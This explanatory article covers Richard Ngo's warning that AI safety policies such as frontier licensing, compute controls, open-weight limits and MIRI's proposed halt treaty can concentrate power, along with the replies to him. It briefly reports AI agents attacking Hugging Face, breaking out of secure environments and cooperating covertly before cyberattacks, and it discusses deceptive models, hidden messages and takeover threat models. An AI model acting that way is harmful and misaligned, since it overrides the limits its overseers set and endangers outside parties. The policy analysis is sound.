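# Richard Ngo's warning that AI safety policy can concentrate power

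## Who Richard Ngo is and which safety policies his warning concerns

Richard Ngo is a researcher and writer on artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has argued, in essays, talks and threads on X, that people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI tend to seek influence and to favour central control of the technology. He says both tendencies can backfire or put dangerous power in few hands. Ngo takes the risks seriously and has worked since 2018 on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing great harm. His warning is about the proposed remedies, especially those aimed at "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time.

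Ngo grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam and studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then machine learning at Cambridge. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in an interview that he was a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, until about 2020. He then spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought him in as the company's futurist. He worked on governance and forecasting there from 2021 to 2024. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, also credits him with designing AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence. When he resigned in November 2024, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world, as the newsletter Transformer reported in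 *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He has worked independently since. In 2026 he gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups, because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining OpenAI's board. Ngo wrote then that fear of displeasing executives had governed many of his actions at OpenAI. His writing about influence therefore draws partly on his own experience at the company, with which he is now openly in dispute.

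### Four kinds of safety policy

**Frontier licensing** would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing the most capable models. Supporters argue that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so testing has to come before release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper, made this case. Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, attacked it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* and pointed out that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Under licensing, the office that grants the licences decides which firms may build the strongest systems. Firms that already have a licence also benefit, because newcomers must apply for one before they can compete. The comparison with other dangerous industries still has support inside the companies. According to Constantin (2026), in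 *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, David Robinson, formerly in charge of transparency for OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called in *The Atlantic* for laboratories to operate the way nuclear power stations do.

**Compute controls** are rules on who may own or use the chips that train advanced AI. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which officials can count because, unlike code, they are physical objects. Mild versions ask developers to report large training runs, or ask cloud companies to check who their customers are. Stricter ones limit exports or build monitoring into the chip itself. Howard quotes the policy researcher Yo Shavit on the purpose: governments may need to enforce rules at home and verify one another's compliance with a future treaty. Stricter versions give governments more power: under a reporting rule, a government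 learns who is training what, but under a full licensing regime for chips, it can decide who may do large-scale computing at all. Cloud companies become gatekeepers either way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, goes furthest. It proposes halting advanced AI development, which would depend on controlling chips.

**Limits on open weights** restrict the release of a model's trained parameters, or weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the fullest safety case for such limits in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards or train the model further to add dangerous abilities. Release is also irreversible. If a flaw is found, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and malicious users have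 good reason not to. Seger and colleagues accept that open release has done more good than harm so far and that it spreads control over AI. For some future models, they expect the risks to outweigh these benefits, and they recommend gradual release or supervised access for researchers, with government enforcement where the stakes are high enough. A developer that keeps the weights decides who may use the model and on what terms, and a regulator may decide whether release is allowed.

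**A single project** would merge frontier development into one national or international body. The safety argument is that a developer without rivals has no reason to cut corners for fear of coming second. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Whoever governed such a body would decide what gets built, how carefully, and who may use it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) mentions several people in AI governance who were considering a Europe-wide AI project because they liked European values. This looser idea would add a developer to the race unless the others agreed to stop.

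The policies depend on one another. A licensing requirement does little if unlicensed firms can still buy the chips, and neither licensing nor a chip register can recall a model whose weights are already public. Someone who starts with a modest version of one policy therefore has a reason to want the next, which is partly why critics tend to treat them as a package. The policies still differ considerably in the powers they hand over, which is easier to see in an actual bill than in a definition.

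### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a leading AI safety organisation. The legislature passed the bill that August.

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by the California Legislature, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If another firm trained a covered model further ("fine-tuning"), the new version was covered if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the bill itself set the minimum costs, so officials could not have extended the rules to small developers on their own authority.

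Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the full text to the state Attorney General on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little supervision; and other harms of similar gravity. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

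The bill also regulated access to computing power. Operators of large data centres had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to do so, keep records for seven years and be able to switch off the customer's machines.

The Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. They applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction without meeting that condition, so a judge could have stopped a release before it caused any harm. No official could have stopped one without going to court.

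The March draft went further on several points, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records.

| | March 2024 draft | Text passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; lower limits for fine-tuned versions |
| Before training | Developer certifies the model's safety under penalty of perjury, or adopts safeguards | Safeguards and a published protocol for every covered model |
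| State body | Frontier Model Division, to review certifications, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General | Board of Frontier Models, to approve regulations |
| Court orders | Injunctions, full shutdown, deletion of the model and its weights | Injunctions, with no express mention of deletion |
| Prices | Public, uniform price list for access to the model | No such duty |

In both versions, the developer judged its own model and could begin training without an official's agreement, so neither was a licensing law. Most of what the legislature removed was regulators' discretion. The Frontier Model Division would have received the developers' certifications and written the guidance they had to follow, whereas the later board had no role in judging individual models. Its nine members had different backgrounds, and one came from the open-source community. The drafters forbade members to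 take instructions from anyone or to hold a financial interest in the firms they regulated. Yet members could be dismissed at any time by whoever had appointed them, and the governor appointed five of the nine. Anyone worried about capture, the process by which a body meant to check a powerful actor comes to serve it, would examine that clause closely. The amendments also removed the bill's price list, one of the few provisions that would have limited the market power of the large developers. They kept a plan for a public computing cluster, subject to funding.

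Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe and did not rule out a California-only law. His reasons did not include concentration of power. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. This is some evidence against the simple view that incumbents welcome safety rules because the rules keep rivals out, although the bill is a weak test of that view because it did not require licences.

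### The rules in force in late 2026

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Attorney General can seek fines, but the law doesn't let any official approve or refuse a model. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore block a model, but providers don't need permission in advance. China's rules come closest to a licence. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering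 many generative AI services to the public. Those rules are as much about political content as about catastrophe.

In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but chose not to release it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Outsiders therefore cannot read what developers are expected to do under the framework or who makes the decisions.

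### Earlier versions of the worry

Before Ngo, Howard connected safety rules with concentrated power in a July 2023 essay. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service built on top of it. People inside the companies keep full access, so they become very powerful if AI does. Everyone else who wants power then has a motive to steal the weights, or to get a senior post at a lab or in the government department that makes the decisions. Howard thought licensing would make matters worse, because the licensing board itself might become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred to regulate the uses of AI, with liability for those who do harm and disclosure when someone connects AI to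 sensitive infrastructure.

Later events have weakened Howard's premise that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott and colleagues report that agents from Anthropic also broke into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Howard could answer that running an agent in a test already counts as use, but a regulator who looks only at products on the market would still miss that use.

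Another critic that year, who had advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, argued against heavy compute controls by comparing chips with uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without intruding on people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, and no known technique can pick out only the dangerous computations while keeping the rest private. Strict chip controls would therefore intrude on many ordinary users, and whoever ran the controls could use them to entrench permanent authoritarian rule, especially where democracy was already weakening. The critic still thought some export controls and customer checks were justified. The language of authoritarian rule comes from this argument and others like it, and is not necessarily Ngo's. Both 2023 critics wrote mainly about the effects of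 the rules once in place, while Ngo would give more attention to the people proposing them.

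## Ngo's argument, from seeking influence to central control of AI

Ngo's essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he still worked at OpenAI, focuses on the people behind the proposals. He argues that the AI safety community keeps acquiring influence and that the rest of society will push back. By the end of 2024 he had also argued that central control of AI would be dangerous even if nobody resisted it.

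### Structural power-seeking

Ngo calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. He accepts that people often have good reasons to gather power and that nobody achieves much without some of it. But outsiders have trouble checking motives, and a sincere campaigner will often take the same job or back the same bill as an ambitious one.

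Ngo's examples are raising a lot of money, gaining influence inside governments and companies, trying to control how AIs acquire their values, preferring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, keeping research or model weights from the public, and recruiting school and college students. He does not rank them, though they bring very different amounts of power. Recruiting a student adds one member to a movement, which is trivial compared with controlling a strong model's weights.

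Ngo thinks AI safety is more power-seeking than most other advocacy groups, and he gives three reasons. First, people in the field tend to judge actions by their consequences, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired outcome soon notices that power would help. Someone guided by fixed rules or ideals of character may find that step distasteful. Second, many people in the field feel unusual urgency and responsibility. They expect the rest of the world to act too late, so they think somebody must have a central plan. Third, the field focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and partly because its subject is abstract. In the comments on the essay, he added rapid growth as a further cause.

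These reasons plausibly explain why AI safety might seek more power than other movements, but they do not establish that it does. Ngo would need to compare it with particular movements, for instance by their budgets or lobbying, and he does not.

Ngo also argues that society resists power-seeking whatever the motive. People often invent justifications for taking power after they have decided to take it, he reasons, so a sensible observer discounts the justification and looks at who would gain power. In the comments he applied this to MIRI, where researchers had discussed an AI just capable enough to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. Their defenders saw a great difference between that plan and replacing the world's governments. Ngo replied that the difference hardly affects how others react, because it is very hard to prove that one is gathering power for the right reasons.

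As evidence of resistance, Ngo lists public criticism of companies that withheld models and of billionaire philanthropists, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values the machines would have, and a movement for faster AI development that rallied around open source. The hostility was real, but these examples alone don't show that power-seeking caused it. Ngo worries that damage to a reputation accumulates, and that both camps then find it harder to think clearly. He does not tell readers to avoid criticism no matter what, because avoiding bad publicity often does people more harm than the publicity would have.

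The essay's last claim is that the "variance" of power-seeking strategies will keep rising, so the gap between their best and worst results will widen. People who took advanced AI seriously early could invest money, time and contacts that will bring them much more power later if AI becomes as important as they expect. But once everyone else sees that control of AI is worth having, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. A safety strategy that depends on winning such a struggle will then become harder to carry out as more comes to depend on it. This argument from incentives needs only the premise that AI will keep growing in importance.

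Ngo therefore recommends work that outsiders can recognise as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing ways to keep power dispersed. He would also worry less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, because he expects the fear to spread as the technology improves. In a later addition, which he thought might be the most important practical point, he warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome, with the US President as a possible exception. He argued that someone who believes this will try to control other people, because they might spoil the plan. When that backfires, the planner becomes more worried and seeks more control.

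The essay says little about regulation, but Ngo discussed it in the comments. He wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking because they would make AI safety people the arbiters, openly or in effect, of which models are allowed. He added that this does not make a proposal bad, but that it has downsides supporters may overlook. He did not go through the proposals one by one. His description fits a licensing office staffed by safety specialists well, but it fits SB 1047, which required no licences, much less well.

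### Central control as a danger in itself

Ngo made his broader case in a talk in Boston shortly before the US election of November 2024, and published it the following March. He was speaking to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good and who have funded and staffed much of AI safety. He told them that their movement had entered a third wave. In the first, up to about 2013, a few writers and academics developed ideas, and in the second their successors built organisations. In the third, the movement was influencing governments and markets. Ngo argued that it was no longer sensible to look for the largest possible effect, because a person who shapes national AI law can do as much harm as good, whereas the founder of a failed start-up loses the investors' money.

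Ngo used environmentalism as a cautionary example. He claimed that campaigners had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, that the environmental review law they won now obstructs clean energy, and that they had held back housing, geoengineering and a genetically modified rice. He credited them with directing money to solar power. He made these claims quickly and without evidence, and told the audience to take them at about 80 percent of their stated strength. He later conceded that "caused" was sloppy without a qualifier. His general point still holds, since a well-meaning movement can win and leave its own cause worse off. The comparison cannot establish whether AI safety resembles environmentalism in this respect.

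Ngo then listed harms that he could imagine AI safety doing:

- It might speed up AI development.
- By blocking open source, it might slow interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
- By centralising power over AI, it might prepare the way for an AI takeover.
- Badly designed rules might stop companies from using safety techniques.
- Heavy bureaucracy might leave Europe without an AI industry, for which he partly blamed the EU's AI Act.
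- Its effect on relations between the United States and China might be bad.
- It might make AI products annoying.

He developed the item about centralised power furthest, with a theory of why people who fear AI disagree about the remedy. He said that technology multiplies what a talented person can do, so that one engineer at Google can change a product for a billion users, while bureaucracies keep growing and nobody inside them can stop the growth. People alarmed by the growing reach of individuals see AI **risk as anarchy**. They worry that a chatbot will let almost anyone do what once took one of the world's best biologists, so they want central control. People alarmed by bureaucracy see **risk as concentration of power**. They fear that a few officials, companies or countries will control the strongest AIs, or that a few AIs will themselves be in control, so they want to decentralise.

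Ngo placed Democrats and East Coast elites mostly in the camp that fears anarchy, and Republicans and West Coast elites, typified by Elon Musk, in the camp that fears concentration. He leaned towards the second camp but said both had reasonable points. He dreaded a safety movement split along party lines. He presented this as a sketch well outside his expertise and told listeners not to believe it but to come up with something better.

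Ngo thinks AI is worse than earlier concentrations of power because whoever controls the AI systems that a whole country relies on could shape, very flexibly, how each person interacts with them. Whoever controls Facebook's algorithm can push public opinion only a little in one direction, and people tend to notice. Ngo made a related point about governments in *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety* (2024). Institutions can hold on to a false belief long after most of their members have privately dropped it, because anyone who contradicts the official line faces condemnation even from people who agree, which is partly how dictators survive. Truthful AI assistants might help officials speak up, he wrote, but central control of the assistants that governments use could make a single narrative easier to maintain.

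Ngo's argument is about what central control would make possible. He does not estimate how likely a government or company is to use it that way, or weigh that likelihood against the chance of a catastrophe that central control might have prevented.

### Checks and balances

Ngo wants institutions that guard against both dangers, and his model is the United States Constitution, whose framers feared anarchy as well as tyranny. He told the Boston audience that the more important AI becomes, the more the rules for it need to resemble a constitution. An agency that could veto or permit new models would not be enough, because neither camp would trust it.

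Ngo admits that he has worked out little of this. In a sketch of a governance plan, he asked how the US government could place observers inside the major AI laboratories, reporting to a regulator, without giving that regulator the motive and the means to act against its political opponents. He expected the answer to involve elected officials who could monitor the executive branch and object to misconduct. He also wants people to study governing *with* AI, for example by using a neutral system to give an independent opinion in a political dispute. He does not say who would train the neutral system or who would vouch for it.

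In the politics thread, Ngo predicted a series of shocks that would break the existing consensus about AI, each followed by a scramble for power. Whoever had a sensible bipartisan proposal ready then could have great influence. The proposal would also have to survive the scramble, and he said he did not know how to ensure that. This timing makes policy harder to design, because a rule drafted with one set of officials in mind may well pass to another set during an emergency.

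### Seizures of power by humans and by AIs

Most AI safety researchers distinguish misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful aims of its own. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk from October 2024, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction. While AI is a tool, it matters who uses it. Once AIs act as agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful on its own, and what follows looks much the same as if the AI had chosen the goal.

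He supported this with parallels in technical work:

| Against misuse by people | Against misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| Monitor what users ask for | Monitor what the AI does |
| Find backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has planted to change a model's behaviour | Find deceptive models that behave well until they switch to another policy |
| Stop jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards | Stop AIs from passing one another hidden messages that set off bad behaviour |

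Ngo replaced the two categories with the **misaligned coalition**, a group of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways", such as a terrorist cell or a law-breaking corporation. He argued that for most purposes the defence is the same whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, even if nobody knows which.

For policy, the size of the coalition matters more than who leads it. Keeping model weights secret looks wise if the danger is terrorists with a biological weapon. But a state with a weapons programme will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and open models may help everyone else defend themselves. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a much smaller problem than one deployed throughout a major military. Safety advocates who think mainly of small groups will therefore favour centralisation, and may strengthen the large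 actors that could do the most damage.

The technical parallels are the best-argued part of Ngo's argument, since a laboratory can check whether the same tools work on both problems. Ngo relies more on the word "illegitimate" but gives it less support. He does not define it, and much of the dispute over safety policy concerns powers that a legislature would grant lawfully. A national AI project approved by Congress would not count as a misaligned coalition at the start, however much power it concentrated.

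In the same month he suggested a new way to describe "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers usually ask whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Ngo preferred to ask whether it would be concentrated in one organisation in one country or distributed among many organisations and countries. His remark does not mention seizures of power, but it fits his argument because a concentrated takeoff leaves few outsiders able to resist whoever ends up in command, human or machine.

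The researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) thought the terms were too vague. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* he distinguished between developing AI, providing it as a service, and controlling what the systems do. A few firms might build all the best models while billions of users direct them, which would make it less plausible that a single AI could seize the world. A commenter answered that whoever owns the models and the machines can cut the users off, which is close to what Ngo fears. Barnett replied that firms depend on their customers' money and that contracts could bind them. Their disagreement matters for policy because a rule that reduces the number of developers is much more dangerous if the owners of AI systems also control them in a crisis.

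### The controls that Ngo accepts

In a 2024 thread on X about open-source AI, Ngo began with a strong presumption in favour of openness. He wrote that open source had driven technical progress for decades and had been essential for interpretability. But he expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the long run, because engineers can strengthen infrastructure but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now, and faster science will produce new weapons of mass destruction. He thought people were too afraid of terrorists and should worry more that a state such as North Korea might become able to kill billions. He also didn't expect a rogue open model spreading across the internet to be much of a threat, since he thought AIs deployed inside influential institutions were better placed to seize power.

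He concluded that open models should ideally stay a year or two behind the best closed ones, to give the world time to find the large risks and prepare. He thought at the time that they already did. If open models looked likely to catch up, he would favour a compulsory disclosure period, an idea he credited to the researcher Sam Marks. It was adapted from the practice of warning software makers about a flaw before publishing it. Defenders would get access to the model first, perhaps through the developer's servers, and the weights would be released later. He wanted the length of the delay fixed in advance, because bureaucracy and special interests could easily stall an open-ended review.

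The fixed delay makes Ngo's objection clearer than his general statements do. A government would have to enforce the delay on every developer of a powerful open model. But it ends on a known date, so no official decides whose model the public may have, whereas a licensing system would have an official decide for each model.

His party preference is harder to connect with the argument. During the Boston talk he said he had just posted a thread on why a Republican victory would probably be better. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* (2025) summarises his reasons: left-wing opinion had captured most elite institutions, bureaucracies were slowly eroding freedom, and people from Silicon Valley might become the core of the Republican Party within five to ten years. The same review called his hope for a government led by technologists closer to wishful thinking in hindsight.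 Ngo wrote in 2025 that it was very unclear whether the new administration was opposing the growth of state power, seizing that power for itself, or flailing. A reader can accept his warning about central control without sharing his judgement of which party would heed it.

### "Situational Awareness" and the race with China

Ngo later came to think that safety arguments had helped to justify an arms race. His main example was "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Aschenbrenner released the essay on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the essay argues that AI able to do any remote job will arrive by about 2027, and that vastly superhuman AI will follow roughly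 a year later and give its owner a decisive military advantage. It also argues that safety work in the United States will be mostly irrelevant if another actor steals the weights.

In a 2026 comment Ngo reconstructed the thinking behind the essay. A race would happen anyway, so it might as well have somewhat better safety features, and calling for one would bring safety ideas to more important people. He recalled that safety advocates at the time also treated an American lead as a safety goal, partly because researchers who worried about AI had more influence in the United States than in China. Ngo called this bad and self-deceptive reasoning. Elsewhere he named the general habit "jumping down the slippery slope": people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and then do a great deal to bring it about, as readers quote him in the discussion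 of *What just happened?*

This is Ngo's interpretation of Aschenbrenner's motives, based on the essay and on knowing him. Ngo had discussed the criticism with Aschenbrenner but did not remember his answers well enough to report them. The example fills a gap in Ngo's earlier argument. In 2024 he had warned that people who seek influence for the sake of safety would meet resistance. If he has read the essay correctly, Aschenbrenner sought influence by offering powerful people something they already wanted, so they had much less reason to resist.

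He sees the same habit in planning for the next decade. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes his complaint about *AI 2040*, a scenario that treats a race between the United States and China as the eventual default and looks for ways to make it safer. Ngo objects that this framing makes trust between the two governments look naive before anyone has considered it. In his own governance sketch, both governments would recognise that advanced AI threatens them more through internal conflict and rogue states than through the other's lead. He calls this a "race to stay standing", but so far he has asserted that it is the true situation without showing how either government could be persuaded of it.

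## The case for central controls and the replies to Ngo

Ngo already accepts that governments need some power over AI, since he proposes a compulsory delay for open models. Supporters of stricter controls think the danger calls for much more. If a public model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, nobody could recall the model. If an AI escaped its developer's control, somebody would have to find and switch off the machines it was running on. In either case, an authority needs the power to act against people who refuse to cooperate. Commenting on the published text of Ngo's Boston talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), Noosphere89 wrote that human survival might require central control of AI development, so safety advocates should be ready to win a struggle over it.

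### MIRI's plan for a halt

MIRI has published the most demanding account of what that authority would need. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools that would let governments stop dangerous AI work worldwide. (The first author is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who distinguished between kinds of concentration.) They count concentration of power among the four main risks that a halt would address, along with loss of control, misuse and war. They treat chips as the best point of control, citing a 2024 paper that Ngo co-wrote.

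They also rate how ready each tool is:

| Target | No technical obstacle | Needs more technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Tracking shipments, inspecting and monitoring data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip factories | Watching for new factories, shutting existing ones | Checking that new chips contain built-in controls |
| Computing | Capping training runs, restricting work at the data centre | Monitoring through software or the chip itself, monitoring home computers |
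| Developers | Compulsory reports, outside testing, espionage, whistleblower channels | AI auditors that look for banned work |
| Models | Limits on open release, access for selected users only | Models that run only on certain hardware or resist further training |
| Researchers | Tracking where key people are and whom they work for | Defining the banned research, monitoring researchers' computers |

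Governments could start spying on developers and tracking individual researchers immediately. Automated auditors, which might detect banned work without exposing everything else, do not exist even as working prototypes. A halt that began soon would therefore rely on the more intrusive methods, which is relevant to Ngo's worry about concentrating power.

But no single plan needs every tool. One option that Barnett and colleagues describe would stop only the production of new AI chips. Rival states could verify this by satellite because chip factories are few, large and expensive. Governments might not have to restrict research at all. This option would be far less intrusive, but it would work only if governments acted before the world had built enough chips to be dangerous. MIRI calls the ideas in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* preliminary and a starting point.

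Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later turned the list into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful states might join. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047 and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

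The treaty also bans some research, because better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and runs below that size are not monitored. A single discovery could shorten the time. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold saving on its own. Governments would enforce the research ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

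Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also considers destroying their infrastructure. Some supporters of a halt would restrict more than the treaty does. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a tentative first draft of an answer. It argues that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are, so prevention essentially means ending AI research and development.

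### A ban as protection against concentrated power

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse the treaty's central data centres, its monitoring of training and its tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse. A private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. If the system obeys its owners, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would prevent that and give governments time to work out who should control such a system.

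This is a serious answer to Ngo because MIRI accepts his standard and claims to meet it better than he does. A council that can forbid large training runs has much less power than the owner of an obedient superintelligence. But the comparison depends on superintelligence coming soon and one group getting it well before anyone else. If progress is slower, or several developers stay level, the treaty concentrates power to prevent a concentration that was not coming. MIRI's main reason for a halt is the risk of extinction, because it expects that nobody will be able to control the first superintelligence. Its argument about power is mostly for people who are more optimistic about control.

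The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest limits on the enforcers, including shared control between countries, narrow authority and transparency. Each government on the council could watch the other, which is a real check on cheating but a weaker one on the two governments acting together. Chinese citizens could not vote out their own representatives, and citizens of other countries could not vote out either side's.

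Governments may restrict AI even if safety advocates never ask them to. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that no government will let dangerous abilities spread through open models. He points to Anthropic's long negotiations before the US administration accepted the release of its model Fable 5. Officials were eventually satisfied with classifiers, filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests, but classifiers cannot work for open models. If Leicht's account is right, US officials already have some of the power of a licensing office without a licensing law to limit it. By Ngo's standard, a public statute that courts could enforce might then be an improvement.

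### Replies to the 2024 essay

Most critics of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* objected to how it portrayed people who campaign for controls. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that asking a government to act is very different from acting oneself. In his view, someone who persuades the United States to stop dangerous AI projects gains only a citizen's negligible share of whatever power the state gains. Ngo replied, as he had about MIRI's own plans, that outsiders will resist either way.

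MIRI's treaty supports Habryka to some extent, since it would put two governments in charge rather than MIRI. Those governments would still need experts to decide which research is dangerous, and people who already worry about AI would be obvious candidates. Habryka's argument also defends the people who campaign for controls more than the controls themselves, because a state that gains the power to stop AI projects is just as powerful even if the campaigners gain nothing.

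Another objection was that "power-seeking" is a loaded name for ordinary advocacy. A commenter imagined Alice, who goes to networking events because she wants a job in housing policy, and said most people would find it ridiculous to call this power-seeking. Ngo replied that a million grains of sand make a heap even though one grain does not. In his sense, Alice is not seeking power by going to one event, but she is if she takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find. Asked whether the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought power any less, he said he had compared AI safety only with "most other advocacy groups" and that it was unfair to demand certainty. His definition is neutral as written, but safety researchers also use "power-seeking" for an AI that turns against people, so readers in that field were unlikely to read it as neutral.

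Several people denied that AI safety is one bloc. One commenter thought that the Bay Area groups had little in common with academics such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Habryka said that Lightcone, the organisation he leads, was built to inform people, not to gather power. He added that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, was barred from supporting it. Ngo compared this with an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that Baptists are a separate matter entirely. He said that a power base looks to outsiders like several overlapping factions, each seeking power for itself. He agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in AI safety but would not say the same of MIRI, which now campaigns for policies that "strongly centralize power".

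Ngo suggested judging whether factions belong together by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. Habryka thought Ngo underestimated the fighting. Habryka himself had urged people to reconsider their ties with effective altruism and called for some of its staff to lose their jobs. Later events support Habryka's view. MIRI wants to halt the work that OpenAI does, while Paul Christiano has agreed to join OpenAI's board. A regulator drawn from "AI safety people" in 2026 could hold almost any view about whether to approve a model.

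The sharpest personal criticism was that Ngo then worked at OpenAI, which was seeking more power than any advocacy group and stood to gain if safety campaigners lost influence. One critic said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Commenters asked for a disclosure, and the essay now includes one. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* also notes that AI companies seek power, which Ngo says he left aside because the public already knows it.

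That is a fair reason to write about something else, but it leaves out the size of the opposition. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, a single group with the approval of David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. If advocates gave up seeking influence, they would leave AI policy to groups like this one. The conflict of interest explains less of Ngo's view than it did in 2024, though, because he has kept that view since leaving the company.

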